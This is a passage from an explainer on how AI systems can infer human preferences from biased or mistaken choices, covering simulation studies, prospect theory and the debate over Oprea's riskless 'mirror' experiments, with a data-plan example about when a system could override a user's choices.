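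Chan and colleagues ran simulations, in which they knew the true rewards, to compare many combinations of the bias a person had and the bias a robot assumed. When the person had a systematic bias and the robot assumed quantal response, the robot's conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. The robot often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

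This sounds more alarming than the grid results, partly because Chan and colleagues used a different measure. They scored the probability that the robot gave to the true rewards, so a robot that was confident and wrong scored very badly. Their simplest worlds had 64 possible sets of rewards, and a robot that had seen nothing gave the true one a probability of 1.6%. If watching a biased person lowers this to 0.1%, the robot would have done better not to watch. Shah and colleagues measured only how well a system could act on its best guess, and it may act well even if the inferred rewards are far off. The probabilities matter more for a robot that must decide whether it is sure enough to act without asking.

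### How a bias can reveal more than rational choice

Chan and colleagues also found that a robot can infer people's preferences more easily when they are biased than when they are rational, if it has a correct model of the bias. In a simulation of a car merging into traffic, the robot had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the manoeuvre looked much the same whatever the preferences, and the robot did no better than guessing, at 25%. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the robot gave the true preferences a probability of about 50% (a geometric average). A shortsighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, which made the preference obvious.

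Random errors can be informative too. A perfect maximiser who likes A better than B always picks A, whether the gap in utility is 1, 2 or 5. Someone with a precision of 1 picks A 73%, 88% or 99% of the time for those same gaps, so the robot can estimate the gap from how often they pick A. This works only if the robot already knows the precision; otherwise it can recover only the product of precision and gap.

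In the simplest simulated worlds, every bias that Chan and colleagues tried, except one, could at some strength make people's choices more informative about their reward functions than rational choices would be. The exception was a version of prospect theory with loss aversion, the bias that network researchers most often add to their models. All the people in these tests were simulated, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the robot's answer.

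Minae Kwon and colleagues tested a similar idea with real people in 2020. They gave robots a version of prospect theory to predict what their human partners would do under uncertainty, such as when choosing between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130. These robots predicted risky choices more accurately than robots that assumed quantal response, and people worked with them more safely and efficiently. Such a robot only needs to predict its partner, so it doesn't matter whether the partner's caution is a preference or a mistake.

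### Simulated humans against expected-utility AIs

People and AI systems may also compete. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated humans with the standard prospect-theory parameters playing seven two-player games against AIs that learn to maximise expected utility. Each player had two actions, and no real people took part.

Neither the simulated humans nor the AIs had a clear overall advantage. Simulated humans who learned from experience beat the AIs in one-off matching pennies and roughly drew with them when the game was repeated. They did badly in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places. Prospect theory rarely changed their choices in some games, but it changed nearly half of them in one lopsided version of matching pennies.

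Another type of simulated human knew all the payoffs and never learned. When two of these players played chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, they crashed every time. In the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places, they never met.

These failures came from how the players predicted each other, not from prospect theory. Each player assumed that their opponent would see their choice and make the response that was best for the opponent, then chose the action that would give the best result for themselves. In chicken, each player therefore kept going, expecting the other to swerve. The calculation involved no uncertainty, and prospect theory always values a larger payoff more than a smaller one, so a player who maximised expected utility would have made the same choices. The same stubbornness succeeded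 against the AIs, which learned to give way.

The AIs had no model of the humans' biases, so the simulations can't show how much an AI could gain by learning and exploiting them.

### Preference or mistake?

Suppose a system chooses data plans for Ana based on her past choices. In the earlier pricing example, she refused a $40 plan that was worth $45 a month to her on average, because she gave too little weight to the 90% chance that it would work.

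If the designer includes this probability weighting in Ana's utility function, the system will also refuse such plans for her. If the designer treats it as an error in how she chooses, the system will accept the plan and make her $5 a month better off on average. Both versions fit her past choices equally well. Systems based on quantal response already make a similar distinction, since they treat random slips as errors and don't reproduce them, but treat everything systematic as something the person wants.

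A company can predict whether Ana will subscribe without knowing whether her past refusals reflect her preferences or are mistakes. The difference matters for a system that acts for her, because if her refusals are mistakes, the system will repeat them more reliably than she does.

### The same patterns without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate the two by removing the risk. He showed people 100 boxes containing sums of money. In the risky version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, they would receive the average amount in the 100 boxes.

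If 90 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror pays exactly $22.50, so a person's attitude to risk can't justify valuing it at any other amount. The experimenter therefore gets choices by people whose goal is known, the kind of data that helped Shah and colleagues' network.

In the main experiment, 184 people valued twelve sets of boxes, both as real gambles and as mirrors. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. For example, people overvalued mirrors in which only a few boxes contained a gain.

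Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong without risk as with it. Suppose half of the boxes contain $14 and the other half contain a loss of $10. The mirror pays the average of the boxes, a sure $2, so anyone who prefers nothing to the mirror is giving up $2. Overall, 82% of subjects showed the classic patterns without risk, and only 14% showed them with risk but not without it. Oprea concludes that much of the evidence for prospect theory reflects mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that such patterns shouldn't guide judgements about what is good for people.

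Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing design. They found that 75% of the subjects made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

Confused people can produce the fourfold pattern by answering at random, as one of the critics explains on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Suppose the possible answers run from $0 to $25, so that random answers average $12.50. If a quarter of the subjects answer at random and the rest are exactly right, a mirror worth $2.50 gets an average value of $5, and one worth $22.50 gets $20. The subjects seem to overweight small shares and underweight large ones, even though none of them does. Oprea's data show clear signs of confusion. About 21%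 of the subjects put a higher value on a smaller chance of the same prize, or made a similar error, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

Oprea responds that some of these criticisms are aimed at claims he didn't make. In a separate reply to the blog post, he denies that his paper rejects prospect theory. He accepts the theory as a description of what people do, and asks what exactly it describes.

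The results of the 25% who made no errors suggest that some of the pattern really is a response to risk. But people who understand the instructions may also be better at working out averages, so we can't tell from their results how much of everyone else's behaviour is a mistake. When Oprea repeated the experiment with students and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern in the mirrors was 82% as strong as in the gambles, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. We would expect this if both mistakes and attitudes to risk play a part.

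Experiments using simple choices between two options, which random answers distort less, have also produced conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Vieider in which people treated mirrors and gambles almost identically. Data Colada reports one by Wu, a co-author of the critique, that found large differences between the two.

### Identifying mistakes

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying mistakes, using more than 74,000 decisions by over 4,000 people. It defines a choice as improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but a perfect ability to calculate, would choose differently. This definition covers sensible shortcuts as well as careless errors.

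Their results for Oprea's approach largely support his critics. They studied risk aversion over small sums and the common ratio effect, which is related to the Allais problem. In the common ratio effect, people's preference between two gambles changes when the chances of winning in both are reduced by the same factor. When people understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk, these patterns became much weaker in those tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. They didn't test the fourfold pattern directly.

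Measuring people's confidence led to the opposite conclusion, that the people who did not show these patterns were the ones making mistakes. But low confidence often meant only that people weren't sure the gamble would turn out well. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, a response to this part of the study, distinguishes being certain that a decision is the best one from being certain of receiving the money. A system that asks its users how sure they are would have to make the same distinction.

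The third method is to check whether people understood the choice in front of them. By this test, small-stakes risk aversion and the common ratio effect were not mistakes. The test produced few false alarms in the riskless tasks, where the right answer was known, but it missed many choices that could have been better. Bernheim and colleagues consider false alarms the more serious problem when the result could justify overruling someone's choice.

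Before it overrides Ana's refusals, a system choosing her data plan could tell her that the plan's connection fails in about one month out of ten, check that she has understood, and ask again. If she now accepts the plan, her earlier refusals were probably mistakes. If she still refuses, that is good reason to respect her choice.

But the wording of the explanation could affect her answer. If the system tells her that she would gain $5 a month on average, it suggests that she should care about the average. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. The designer should therefore try several wordings, and be slow to override Ana if her answer depends on the wording.
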